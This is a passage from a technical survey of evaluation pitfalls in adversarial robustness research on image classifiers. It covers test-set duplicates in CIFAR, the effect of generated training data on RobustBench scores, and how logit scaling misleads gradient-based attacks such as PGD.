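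The table applies the formula to three test sets. The first two rows use Barz and Denzler's duplicate counts and ResNet-110's accuracy. In these rows, an image is eligible if ResNet-110 classifies it correctly. The third test set is invented. 40% of its images are duplicates, and the model correctly classifies 99% of the duplicates and 70% of the rest. All transfer rates are assumed, and $T_{other}$ is 50% in every row.

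| Test set | $p$ | $q$ | Measured rate if $T_{dup}$ = 30% | Bias | Bias if $T_{dup}$ = 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9% | 3.0% | 49.4% | −0.6 points | −1.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.9% | 11.7% | 47.7% | −2.3 points | −5.8 points |
| Invented dataset | 40.0% | 48.5% | 40.3% | −9.7 points | −24.3 points |

If duplicates were easier to fool, with $T_{dup} = 70\%$, the biases would be the same size but positive.

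On CIFAR-10, the bias is negligible for most purposes. With 1,000 eligible images and a transfer rate near 50%, sampling error is already about 3 points in either direction at the 95% level. Recht and colleagues' larger count would raise $q$ to about 8.6% for a model with 93% accuracy and change the bias to −1.7 points. On CIFAR-100, duplicates could account for a reported improvement of two or three points. The duplication level in the third row is realistic for some datasets, such as the malware benchmarks in Larson and Leach's audit, but the 20-point gap between the transfer rates is still an assumption.

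### When duplicates distort a comparison

A comparison between two targets, A and B, is distorted only if the bias differs between them. If $g$ stands for the gap $T_{dup} - T_{other}$, the error in the measured difference is

$$(T_A - T_B) - (T_{A,other} - T_{B,other}) = q_A g_A - q_B g_B.$$

For example, suppose two CIFAR-100 targets have transfer rates of 50% and 40% on images without copies, and both rates are 20 points lower on duplicates. If $q$ is 11.7% for both targets, each measured rate falls by 2.3 points and the difference is still 10 points.

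Unequal accuracy has little effect here. If target B classified only 60% of all images and 90% of duplicates correctly, its $q$ would be 13.4% and its bias −2.7 points, so the measured difference would be 10.3 points instead of 10. The effect is larger when the targets differ in the gap between their transfer rates on duplicates and on other images. If B had no such gap, the measured difference would shrink to 7.7 points.

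The gap between an attack's success rates on duplicates and on other images could differ between two targets if one trained on a cleaned dataset, or if its training method kept it from fitting individual images closely. Comparing two attacks on the same target removes these differences, but the attacks could still respond differently to duplicates. If both attacks succeed 60% as often on duplicates as on other images, and duplicates make up a fraction $q$ of the test images, each attack's measured success rate is $1 - 0.4q$ times its rate on the other images, so the attacks' ranking can't change.

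Many duplicates can reverse which of two targets appears harder to fool. In the invented dataset, suppose target A trained on the copies and has transfer rates of 30% on duplicates and 50% on the rest. Target B trained on a cleaned version of the training set and has a rate of 45% on all images. A's measured rate is 40.3%, so A appears harder to fool than B, even though its rate on images without copies is 5 points higher.

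### Experiments on shared training data

*Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) varied how much training data and how many classes the source and target models shared. Each model trained on half of the available images, so the training sets stayed the same size at data overlaps of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Both models had the same architecture, and most results are averages over five runs.

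The attack was PGD with up to 1,000 steps and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget is about 76 of 255 levels, far more than the usual 8. Richards and colleagues measured success as the target's clean accuracy minus its accuracy under attack, not as a share of eligible images. They then correlated success with each kind of overlap.

| Dataset | Training epochs | Correlation with shared data | Correlation with shared classes |
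|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (greyscale clothing) | 10 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 ImageNet classes) | 200 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Attacks generally worked better on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet when the models shared more training data, but worse on CIFAR-10. These figures are correlations, which measure how consistent a trend is but not its size, so they can't be used to estimate how many points a given overlap adds or removes.

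Richards and colleagues say the cause of the unexpected patterns is unknown. One possibility is training time, which they don't separate from the choice of dataset. The models trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, only on the two datasets with strong positive correlations. Longer training lets a network fit individual images more closely, which could make shared images matter more. The architectures also differed between some datasets, so the change of sign between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 may have little to do with the images themselves.

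The pattern also depended on the attack. Richards and colleagues tried a version of PGD that, at each step, hides a random selection of the source's logits, computes a perturbation, and averages the results over 100 such selections. They wanted to stop the attack from relying on classes that the target might not have. With this attack, success rose more regularly with the amount of shared data on both CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet.

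This design also changes which models have copies of the test images. Consider a test image with one copy in the original training set, in a class that both models use. With no overlap, the copy can be in the source's half or the target's half, but not both. With full overlap, both models train on the copy or neither does. Recording the result for each test image and which models trained on its copy would therefore allow a direct estimate of all three effects. Richards and colleagues report only averages over the test images, so their results don't include the values of $T_{dup}$ and $T_{other}$, which had to be assumed in the calculations above.

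Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, varied the source of the training data rather than the amount of overlap. They used Bing and Google to build two datasets for each of three tasks: telling bicycles from motorcycles, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each dataset they collected an average of 14,264 images, removed 254 duplicates with software and 1,854 unsuitable images by hand, and kept 10,000. They trained 72 models, using three architectures and four class balances, and ran nearly 13,000 tests.

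In their results, architecture appears to matter more than where the training images came from. Attacks generally worked better when the source and target models had the same architecture, even if one had trained on Bing images and the other on Google images. When the architectures differed, many attacks failed almost completely.

The evidence for an effect of the data source is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained to Google-trained models with attacks in the opposite direction, using the most unbalanced training sets. They saw a partial difference for men and women and almost none for cats and dogs, yet the significant test result they report ($p = 0.01$) is for cats and dogs. The models had different data sources in both directions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing a source.

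The two datasets may also have shared some photographs, because both search engines can return the same picture. Alecci and colleagues removed duplicates within each dataset but do not mention checking for duplicates across the two. If a Bing test image was also in the Google training set, a Google-trained target would have been trained on that image, while the Bing-trained source would not.

Neither experiment measured whether shared data makes gradients more alike. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) come closer in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*. They hypothesise that two models trained on the same data distribution have gradients with higher cosine similarity than two trained on different distributions. To test this, they changed how the source model used the CIFAR-10 training set.

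The table gives the success rates of untargeted PGD attacks on two standard target networks, with a budget of 8/255. The rows for altered images show the strongest setting for each method.

| How the source trained | VGG-16 target | DenseNet-121 target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 71.4% | 93.0% |
| Cutout: hide part of each image | 53.1% | 80.4% |
| Mixup: blend pairs of images and their labels | 27.6% | 40.7% |
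| CutMix: paste part of one image into another and mix the labels | 15.7% | 22.6% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation: seek weights whose loss stays low after small changes to them | 94.1% | 99.6% |

All three ways of altering the images made the source's gradients less similar to the target's, as the hypothesis predicts. They also mostly made those gradients less stable under small changes to the input, which Zhang and colleagues consider a separate cause of poor transfer. The fall in transfer therefore can't be attributed entirely to less similar gradients.

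These results also show that a shared training set does not guarantee a high transfer rate. The source and target started from the same images in every row, yet the transfer rate to VGG-16 ranged from about 16% to 94%. An experiment on duplicates would need to keep the training method fixed, because differences in method could easily hide the effect of the duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability of transfer. One term reduces the bound in proportion to $\sqrt{2-2S}$, where $S$ is the lowest gradient similarity between the two models on any image. If the gradients were more similar on a few duplicates, this minimum would normally stay the same. The bound therefore can't be used to tell whether duplicates transfer better than other images.

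### Training on relabelled adversarial images

In one experiment related to transfer, duplicates would mostly work against the reported result. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help classify ordinary images. They chose a new label for each CIFAR-10 training image and perturbed the image until a standard classifier assigned it that label. The perturbation had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, so a picture labeled "cat" might still look like a dog. They then trained a new network on the perturbed images with their new labels and tested it on the original test set with the correct labels.

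Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels in two ways. They either drew each label at random from all ten classes, which left about a tenth of the images with their true label, or shifted every label to the next class, which left none. The new networks classified 63.3% of the test images correctly after training with random labels and 43.7% after training with shifted labels, compared with 95.3% after normal training. Guessing would give 10%. Nearly all the training labels would look wrong to a person, so Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations themselves carried information about the new classes.

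They also linked this result to transfer by training five architectures on the images with shifted labels. The architectures that reached higher test accuracy were also fooled more often by transferred attacks when trained normally. This fits their explanation that attacks transfer because models share features.

Suppose a test image of a dog has a copy in the training set. After relabelling, the copy still looks like the dog but has another label. A network that memorises the copy and recognises the test image will give it the copy's label, which is wrong. This happens for every memorised duplicate with shifted labels, and for about nine in ten with random labels.

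Duplicates could help indirectly. Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations using a classifier trained on the original images with their correct labels, including the copies of test images. Perturbations towards a class might therefore contain traces of what the classifier learned from those copies. The size of any such effect is unknown, but the number of duplicates limits it.

The table shows what the accuracy would be on test images without copies under two extreme assumptions. In one, the network gives the copy's new label for every duplicate. In the other, it classifies every duplicate correctly.

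| New labels | Duplicates in test set | Measured accuracy | If it repeats every copy's label | If it gets every duplicate right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.86% | 63.3% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Random | 8% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 60.1% |
| Shifted | 2.86% | 43.7% | 45.0% | 42.0% |
| Shifted | 8% | 43.7% | 47.5% | 38.8% |

Even in the worst case, the network classifies 38.8% of the remaining images correctly, nearly four times the rate expected from guessing, so duplicates can't explain the result.

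Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 test set. The network trained with shifted labels scored 44%, about the same as on the original test set, and the one trained with random labels scored 55%. Ordinary networks lose about eight points on the new set, and Ilyas and colleagues report that both of their networks did better than the usual relationship between the two sets predicts. This is further evidence that the result doesn't depend on particular images in the original test set, although the two sets differ in difficulty.

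Random labels allow another kind of leakage, unrelated to duplicates. A perturbation towards "cat" may slightly change features that people can see, and these can help predict the new label. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, which found that this leakage could produce a small amount of test accuracy. With shifted labels, the visible features point mainly to the wrong class, so the 43.7% accuracy is stronger evidence even though it is the lower figure.

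Nakkiran repeated the experiment with shifted labels and added a control. Besides ordinary PGD perturbations, he made a second kind meant to fool the source model but not others. At each step, the attack lowered both the source's loss on the new label and the average loss of ten other ResNet-18s on the true label. With a budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD examples made newly trained networks give the intended wrong label in 52.1% of cases, compared with 0.8% for the second kind. He then trained a new network on each kind of perturbed image.

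| Perturbations in the training images | Test accuracy on true labels | Test accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, $\ell_\infty$ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, Euclidean | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, Euclidean | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both kinds of training set started from the same CIFAR-10 images, with the same duplicates and shifted labels, and differed only in their perturbations. When the perturbations did not transfer, the network learned to predict the shifted labels from the visible pictures, and its accuracy on the true labels fell almost to zero. The duplicates alone therefore did not produce the accuracy that Nakkiran found with ordinary PGD.

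His replication also gave a less striking result than the original. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, his network chose the shifted label more often than the true one, whereas the network in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment chose the true label in 43.7% of cases and the shifted label in 16.2%. The two experiments used different perturbation budgets and numbers of attack steps, so the attack's settings seem to strongly affect how much a network learns from the perturbations rather than the visible image.

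## Training images that resemble test images in adversarial training

Duplicates inflate clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, but they could inflate robust accuracy more. Under attack, adversarially trained networks often classify nearly all of their training images correctly but only about half of new ones, so a network could be much more likely to classify a test image correctly if the training set contains a copy of it.

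### The gap between training and test images under attack

The gap grows with network size. A WideResNet is a residual network with extra channels in each layer, and a width of 10 means ten times as many as a width of 1. The table covers 28-layer WideResNets of different widths after adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The last two columns give the inflation estimated with the mixture formula, using Barz and Denzler's 2.86% share of duplicates and assuming that each network is as accurate on duplicates as on its training images. The inflation is then about 2.9% of the gap between training and held-out accuracy.

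| Width | Clean accuracy, training / held-out | Accuracy under attack, training / held-out | Clean inflation (points) | Inflation under attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2% / 82.4% | 50.9% / 42.9% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 97.7% / 84.9% | 66.9% / 44.0% | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 99.7% / 85.5% | 80.8% / 43.7% | 0.42 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 100.0% / 85.5% | 89.6% / 44.1% | 0.43 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 100.0% / 87.6% | 98.9% / 48.9% | 0.37 | 1.47 |

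An attack barely changes the estimate for the narrowest network. For the widest network, the gap under attack is 50 points, four times the clean gap, and the possible inflation is also four times as large.

Training images that resemble test images can distort comparisons between small and large models. The network of width 10 leads the one of width 1 by 6.0 points under attack, but subtracting the estimated effect of these images reduces the lead to 4.7 points. The same correction reverses a closer comparison, in which width 3 leads width 1 by 0.8 points before the correction and trails it by 0.04 points afterward. With Recht and colleagues' 8% share of duplicates, the lead of width 10 over width 1 would shrink to 2.3 points.

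The true effect is probably smaller. Most duplicates differ from the matching training images in crop or colour, so a network may resist attacks on them less well than attacks on the exact images it trained on. Adversarially trained networks also show robust overfitting, in which further training improves robustness on the training images but not on new ones. Many researchers stop training early to avoid this, which leaves a smaller gap between robustness on training images and on new ones.

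Nobody seems to have published robust accuracy on ciFAIR, Barz and Denzler's cleaned test sets. *Watertight Data Splits* announces a further cleaned version called ciFAIRer and a comparison of network architectures on all three versions, but does not mention attacks.

As a simpler check that needs no new images, researchers could attack an existing model on the original test set and compare its robust accuracy on the 286 known duplicates and the other 9,714 images. The sampling error on 286 images is about 6 points, small enough to detect a gap near 50 points. Running the same attack on a network that never trained on the copies would show whether the duplicates are simply easier to classify.

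### How generated images entered adversarial training

Adversarial training benefits from far more data than the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. Researchers first took extra images from Tiny Images, which is also the source of the CIFAR test images. This could add more copies of test images to the training data unless someone filters them out. By 2021, the best model trained with extra images had a robust accuracy of 65.87%, compared with 57.14% for the same model trained without them.

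Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, tried to close that gap using only the original training set. They trained an image generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 training images, generated new images, and used the classifier to label them. They then adversarially trained a second classifier on a mixture of original and generated images. Their best generator was a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps.

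In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced the DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model that generates images of a requested class, so the images need no separate labelling. The table shows results for one large architecture, WRN-70-16, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
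| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million, DDPM | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| 100 million, DDPM | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million, EDM | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Wang and colleagues report that every top RobustBench model trained without external datasets already used DDPM images. They also found that EDM images eliminated robust overfitting, so the large training–test gaps in the WideResNet table probably don't apply to these models. The method has since spread to larger datasets, and *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack.

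### Pan and colleagues' objection

These gains may partly come from generated images that resemble test images. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that a very large generated dataset will naturally contain images whose features closely match those of particular test images. They call this an "Implicit Information Advantage" and suggest that RobustBench may overestimate how well the models generalise. They compare images by their features rather than pixel by pixel, so their "near-duplicates" include images that merely resemble a test image. A generated image doesn't come from a camera shot, so it is a near-duplicate in Barz and Denzler's sense only if the generator has reproduced a photograph.

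Pan and colleagues report three findings:

- Generated datasets are significantly more similar to the test set than the original training images are.
- The test images that gain the most robustness have the highest similarity scores.
- Training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the most similar 1%, can give about as much robustness as training on all of them.

The number of generated images could by itself produce the first result. A million images, whether generated or newly photographed, give each test image twenty times as many chances of a close match as 50,000 training images do. Pan and colleagues accept that the similarity is inherent in generating so many images. But new test photographs from the same source would match the generated images equally closely, so the model's accuracy on them should be just as high.

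The second finding fits either explanation. If training on a generated image helps the classifier on all similar images, it should improve most on the images closest to generated ones, whether or not they are in the test set.

The third result is the most striking because 1% of a million images is only 10,000, which suggests that most of a generated dataset is redundant. However, choosing training images by their similarity to the test set uses information about the test set, which ordinary training on generated images does not. The subset's success therefore can't show that the full dataset works in the same way. Training on the other 99% would be a better test. If robust accuracy stayed the same, the models would not depend on the closest matches.

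These models are also unlikely to memorise individual generated images because of how they are trained. In Wang and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 run, four-fifths of the 100 million training examples came from a set of 50 million generated images. On average, the network saw each generated image 1.6 times and each original image 400 times. A generated match could still help if the training set contained many similar images, but that is closer to learning a region of the image distribution than to memorising a copy. Nobody seems to have published a reply to Pan and colleagues.

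### How test information could reach a generator

Images from a generator trained only on the official training set depend on that set and on random numbers. Information about a particular test image can then reach the classifier only if the training set contains a copy of that image, or if researchers choose the generator or its settings based on test results.

The first route is real, because image generators can reproduce some of their training images almost exactly, but the number of duplicates limits its effect. Suppose Wang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model withstood attacks on every duplicate. If duplicates made up 2.86% of the test images, its score of 70.69% would be inflated by at most 0.9 points, and if they made up 8%, by at most 2.5 points. The model beat the previous best model trained without external data by 4.58 points and the best model trained without generated images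 by 13.55 points, so duplicates alone can't explain either gain.

The possible inflation is much larger on CIFAR-100, where duplicates make up 8.91% of the test set and the model's robust accuracy is 42.67%. Under the same extreme assumption, it could reach 5.6 percentage points, while the improvement over the previous best was 8.03 points. Any inflation in the earlier model's accuracy would cancel out some of this in the comparison, but the amount can't be calculated from these figures.

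When a generator is trained on a larger dataset, its training data may include test images. TinyImageNet, for example, is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes and smaller pictures. Wang and colleagues generated a million images for it in two ways. Robust accuracy was 23.40% with a generator trained only on TinyImageNet's training set and 31.30% with one trained on ImageNet. An earlier model without generated images reached 21.56%.

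The ImageNet generator was trained on many more photographs, and some of them may have been TinyImageNet test images. Wang and colleagues also used a larger share of generated images in the second run. Any of these differences could have contributed to the 7.9-point gap, so an overlap check is more important here than for the CIFAR-10 results.

### Evidence that generated images add coverage

The competing explanation is that generated images cover parts of the image distribution that the training set represents poorly, so a classifier learns decision boundaries that work better on new images in general, including the test images.

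Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, give this idea a mathematical form. They define the average robustness of a classifier $h$ on a distribution $D$ as the expected distance from an image to the nearest point that $h$ misclassifies:

$$\text{Rob}(h,D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{h(x')\neq y} d(x',x)\right]$$

If an image moves by some distance, its distance to the nearest misclassified point can change by no more than that. Now suppose that every real image of a class moves until the class has the same distribution as its generated counterpart. The smallest average distance that achieves this, averaged over the classes, is the conditional Wasserstein distance, $\text{cwd}$. For a generated distribution $\tilde D$ with the same mix of classes as $D$, it follows that

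$$|\text{Rob}(h,\tilde D) - \text{Rob}(h,D)| \leq \text{cwd}(D,\tilde D).$$

A classifier that is robust on generated images will therefore be about as robust on real ones if the two distributions are close enough. The bound applies to whole distributions, so no generated image has to match a particular test image. It is also hard to evaluate on real images, so it doesn't show that closeness accounts for the whole measured gain.

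Sehwag and colleagues tested the idea by training a ResNet-18 on a million DDPM images and no real ones. Its robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was 53.1%, compared with 48.7% for a ResNet-18 trained on the 50,000 real images. The more robust network was not trained on the real training set's copies of test images, except in whatever form the generator reproduced them.

Robust accuracy depended heavily on the choice of generator. Training with a million StyleGAN images gave a robust accuracy of only 45.0%, although StyleGAN scored better than the DDPM on FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images match real ones. Sehwag and colleagues proposed another measure, based on how well a classifier can tell generated images from real ones when an attacker may perturb both. Ranking all seven generators by this measure gave the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy.

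Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from each generator and used features from an existing network to find each image's closest match among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. The last column shows how much the generated images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 above its average of 54.44% without them.

| Generator | Closest to a training image | Closest to a test image | Closest to another generated image | Gain in points |
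|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit to each class | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 0.93 |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 1.07 |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 1.55 |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 3.73 |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 6.29 |

Generators whose pictures were more often closest to test images produced larger gains, consistent with Pan and colleagues' second finding. But the share closest to training images rose almost as much. The DDPM's pictures were no closer to the images it had trained on than to images it had never seen, as expected if it had learned the distribution as a whole. By contrast, training images blended with mixup were closest to a training image in 90% of cases and to a test image in 4%. Gowal and colleagues caution that distance in this feature space is an inaccurate measure.

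The pictures in the first row were blurry blobs that resembled almost no test images, so their gain can't come from near matches. But the gain is small. Robust accuracy varied between runs without generated images by a standard deviation of 0.39 points, and Gowal and colleagues report the best of several mixing proportions. The other 5.4 points of the DDPM's gain required more realistic pictures.

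They also studied coverage by treating BigGAN as the true source of images and testing on 10,000 BigGAN pictures that were not in the training data. They trained on 99% Gaussian blobs and 1% BigGAN pictures, and varied how many of the ten classes those pictures covered. Robust accuracy rose as the pictures covered more classes, and larger networks benefited more. With all ten classes, WRN-70-16 scored 17.37 points higher than ResNet-18. This supports the coverage explanation, although BigGAN pictures tend to resemble one another, so some test pictures may have had close matches in the training data.

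The usefulness of generated data depends on more than its closeness to real images. In simulations with Gaussian data, *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) multiplied the mean of the generated data by a factor above 1, moving it away from the true mean. Classifiers trained only on this shifted data did better than those trained on samples from the true distribution. *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness* finds theoretically that a good generator helps greatly against strong attacks, but a poor one can still help somewhat.

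Sehwag and colleagues kept the generated images that were hardest to distinguish from real ones under attack, but this improved robust accuracy over random selection only slightly, by an average of 0.5 points for one type of budget and 0.2 for the other. They selected for closeness to real images in general, whereas Pan and colleagues' subset consists of the generated images most similar to the test set. Better coverage could explain some of that subset's strength, but so could the fact that it was chosen using the test images.

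### An experiment to separate leakage from coverage

A second test set could separate the two explanations, provided that nobody uses it to train or choose anything. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* uses this approach for language models, comparing accuracy on a benchmark with accuracy on held-out questions that require the same abilities. Its Inflation Score measures how much added data widens the gap between the two. If $A$ is accuracy on the benchmark and $B$ is accuracy on the held-out set, this is

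$$(A_{with} - B_{with}) - (A_{without} - B_{without}).$$

Training on synthetic text that resembled the benchmark could inflate scores as much as training on the test questions. This doesn't show that images from a CIFAR generator trained without the test images have the same effect.

For CIFAR-10, researchers could combine the original training and test images, keep one image from each group of duplicates, and randomly split the rest into a training set and two test sets, A and B. The random split would make A and B equally difficult, apart from sampling error. Neither ciFAIR nor Recht and colleagues' new test set can guarantee this. The generator would train only on the new training set. Researchers would then adversarially train classifiers for the same number of steps on the same real images and different selections of generated ones.

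| Generated images added | Expected result if close matches help only with their own test image | Expected result if generated images help through coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All | A and B equal | A and B equal |
| The 1% most similar to A | A higher than B | A and B about equal |
| A random 1% | A and B equal | A and B equal |
| All except the 1% most similar to A | A lower than B | A and B about equal |

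The second and fourth rows would show how generated images help. The first row concerns whether the benchmark score is inflated, and its expected result is the same under both explanations. The generator was not trained on either test set, so close matches should be equally common for both. Even if every gain came from close matches, accuracy on A would still be a fair estimate of accuracy on new images from the same source. Pan and colleagues' findings are therefore better evidence about which generated images are useful than about inflation on RobustBench. Evidence of inflation would require the full generated dataset to improve accuracy more on the public test images than on equally difficult images that no one had used before.

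## How output scale and normalisation can mislead gradient attacks

A network's head can distort a robustness comparison even when the test data contain no duplicates. The loss depends on the size of the logits as well as their order, so two models can make the same prediction on every possible image and still get different robustness scores under the same gradient attack.

### The cosine head and its gradients

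A cosine head ignores the lengths of the embedding $h$ and the class vectors $w_k$, and uses only the angle $\theta_k$ between them:

$$z_k = s\cos\theta_k = s\,\frac{w_k\cdot h}{\|w_k\|\,\|h\|}$$

The scale $s$ is a positive number, and the head has no offsets $b_k$. Every logit lies between $-s$ and $s$, so two logits can differ by at most $2s$. The logits of a linear head have no such limit.

To see how the scale affects an attack, write the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logits:

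$$L = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its derivative is $p_y - 1$ with respect to the true class's logit and $p_i$ with respect to the logit of any other class $i$. The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1-p_y$, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x(z_i - z_y).$$

The attack therefore follows a weighted sum of directions, one for each wrong class. Each direction raises that class's logit relative to the true class's logit, and its weight is the model's probability for that wrong class.

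In a cosine head, the gradient of a logit with respect to the embedding is

$$\nabla_h z_k = \frac{s}{\|h\|}\left(\frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|} - \cos\theta_k\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}\right).$$

The dot product of this vector with $h$ is zero, so the gradient is perpendicular to the embedding, as expected, because stretching the embedding doesn't change its angles. The gradient's length is $s\sin\theta_k/\|h\|$, so doubling the embedding's length makes the gradient half as long.

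A smaller gradient isn't necessarily a problem for the attacker. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and the factor $s/\|h\|$ is the same for every class, so it rescales all the entries together without changing their signs. But the scale also changes the probabilities $p_i$, which can change the signs.

### Scales that are too large or too small

The table shows this for two invented images in a ten-class problem. The clear image has a cosine of 1 with its true class and 0 with the other nine. The borderline image has a cosine of 0.5 with its true class, 0.4 with one rival class and 0 with the other eight.

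| Scale $s$ | Clear image: probability of the true class | Clear image: total probability of the wrong classes | Borderline image: rival's share of the wrong-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.77 | 15.7% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 0.0004 | 87.2% |
| 30 | almost exactly 100% | $8\times10^{-13}$ | 99.995% |

A large scale can cause rounding errors. Most networks run in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits. At $s=30$, the clear image's $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1, so the term $p_y-1$ becomes zero. Single precision can still store the wrong classes' probabilities, which are about $10^{-13}$ each. The attack then raises the wrong classes' logits but no longer lowers the true class's logit, so its direction differs from that of the correct gradient.

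If one logit exceeds all the others by more than about 100, the wrong-class probabilities also underflow to zero. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, and PGD stops moving. A cosine head with $s=30$ can't cause this in the softmax at single precision, because its logits differ by at most 60. In half precision, which some researchers use to save time, a difference of about 17 is enough.

A small scale causes a different problem. At $s=1$, the gradient for the borderline image is large and the computer stores it accurately, but the nearest rival gets only 15.7% of the weight. The rest goes to eight classes that are much harder to reach, so the attack may use its budget on a poor compromise between nine directions. With 1,000 classes and the same cosines, the rival's share would be about 0.15%. A transfer attack that uses such a network as its source has the same problem.

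### Decision-equivalent models are equally robust

Rescaling can change the result of an attack, but it can't change which adversarial examples exist. Suppose that model $f$ predicts the class with the largest logit $z_k(x)$, and model $g$ predicts the class with the largest value of $c(x)\,z_k(x)$. The factor $c(x)$ must be positive and the same for every class, but it may differ between images. For any two classes $j$ and $k$,

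$$z_j(x) > z_k(x) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c(x)\,z_j(x) > c(x)\,z_k(x).$$

Both models therefore rank the classes in the same order for every input, perturbed or not, so they always predict the same class (they are decision-equivalent). Any perturbation that makes one misclassify an image does the same to the other, so their robust accuracy in the strict sense is identical at every perturbation budget.

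Multiplying all logits by ten sets $c(x)=10$, and normalising a nonzero embedding before a linear head without offsets sets $c(x)=1/\|h(x)\|$. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, also note that the embedding's length doesn't affect the predicted label when the head has no offsets.

If an attack leaves $f$ with 60% accuracy and $g$ with 45%, both numbers are upper bounds on the robust accuracy that the two models share. That accuracy is therefore at most 45%, and the 15-point difference comes entirely from the attack.

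Pang and colleagues measured a similar effect on a single network, an ordinarily trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10. They attacked it with and without normalising the embedding in the attack's loss. After two steps of PGD, the network's accuracy was 50.37% without normalisation and 33.75% with it. Normalisation made the attack stronger here because it removed the gradient component that only changed the embedding's length.

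The proof doesn't cover every change to a head. For example, normalising the embedding can change predictions if the head has offsets. Suppose the embedding has length 10, class A has a dot product of 5 and no offset, and class B has a dot product of 4 and an offset of 0.5. The linear head predicts A, by 5 to 4.5. After normalisation, it predicts B, by 0.9 to 0.5.

Normalising the class vectors can also change predictions. If class A's vector has length 2 and a cosine of 0.5 with the embedding, and class B's has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, a linear head without offsets predicts A and a cosine head predicts B. Retraining with a new head also changes the embedding, so it can raise or lower the network's actual robustness.

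Small logits alone don't make a network robust. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with several methods of limiting the logits. One method passed each logit through the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps its output between −1 and 1. These networks had small logits but were still vulnerable when the inputs to the function were large. Under the assumptions of their proof, minimising the training loss keeps pushing those inputs towards infinity. Adding such a function to a trained network would not change its predictions, because the function preserves the order of the logits.

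### Rescaling tests and scale-invariant losses

Croce and Hein (2020) show in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the scale of a network's logits can badly mislead an attack. They divided the logits of a published CIFAR-10 network by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which left its predictions unchanged, and ran 100 steps of PGD on each version with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. Dividing the logits restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

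Their full evaluation includes the same network. A PGD-type attack with the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 79.67%, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%. Changing the loss and aiming at particular wrong classes brought it down to 41.16%. The new loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $r$ is the largest logit of any wrong class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. If the three largest logits are 8, 6 and 3, and the true class has the 8, the loss is $(6-8)/(8-3) = -0.4$. Multiplying every logit by ten gives $(60-80)/(80-30)$, which is also $-0.4$. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

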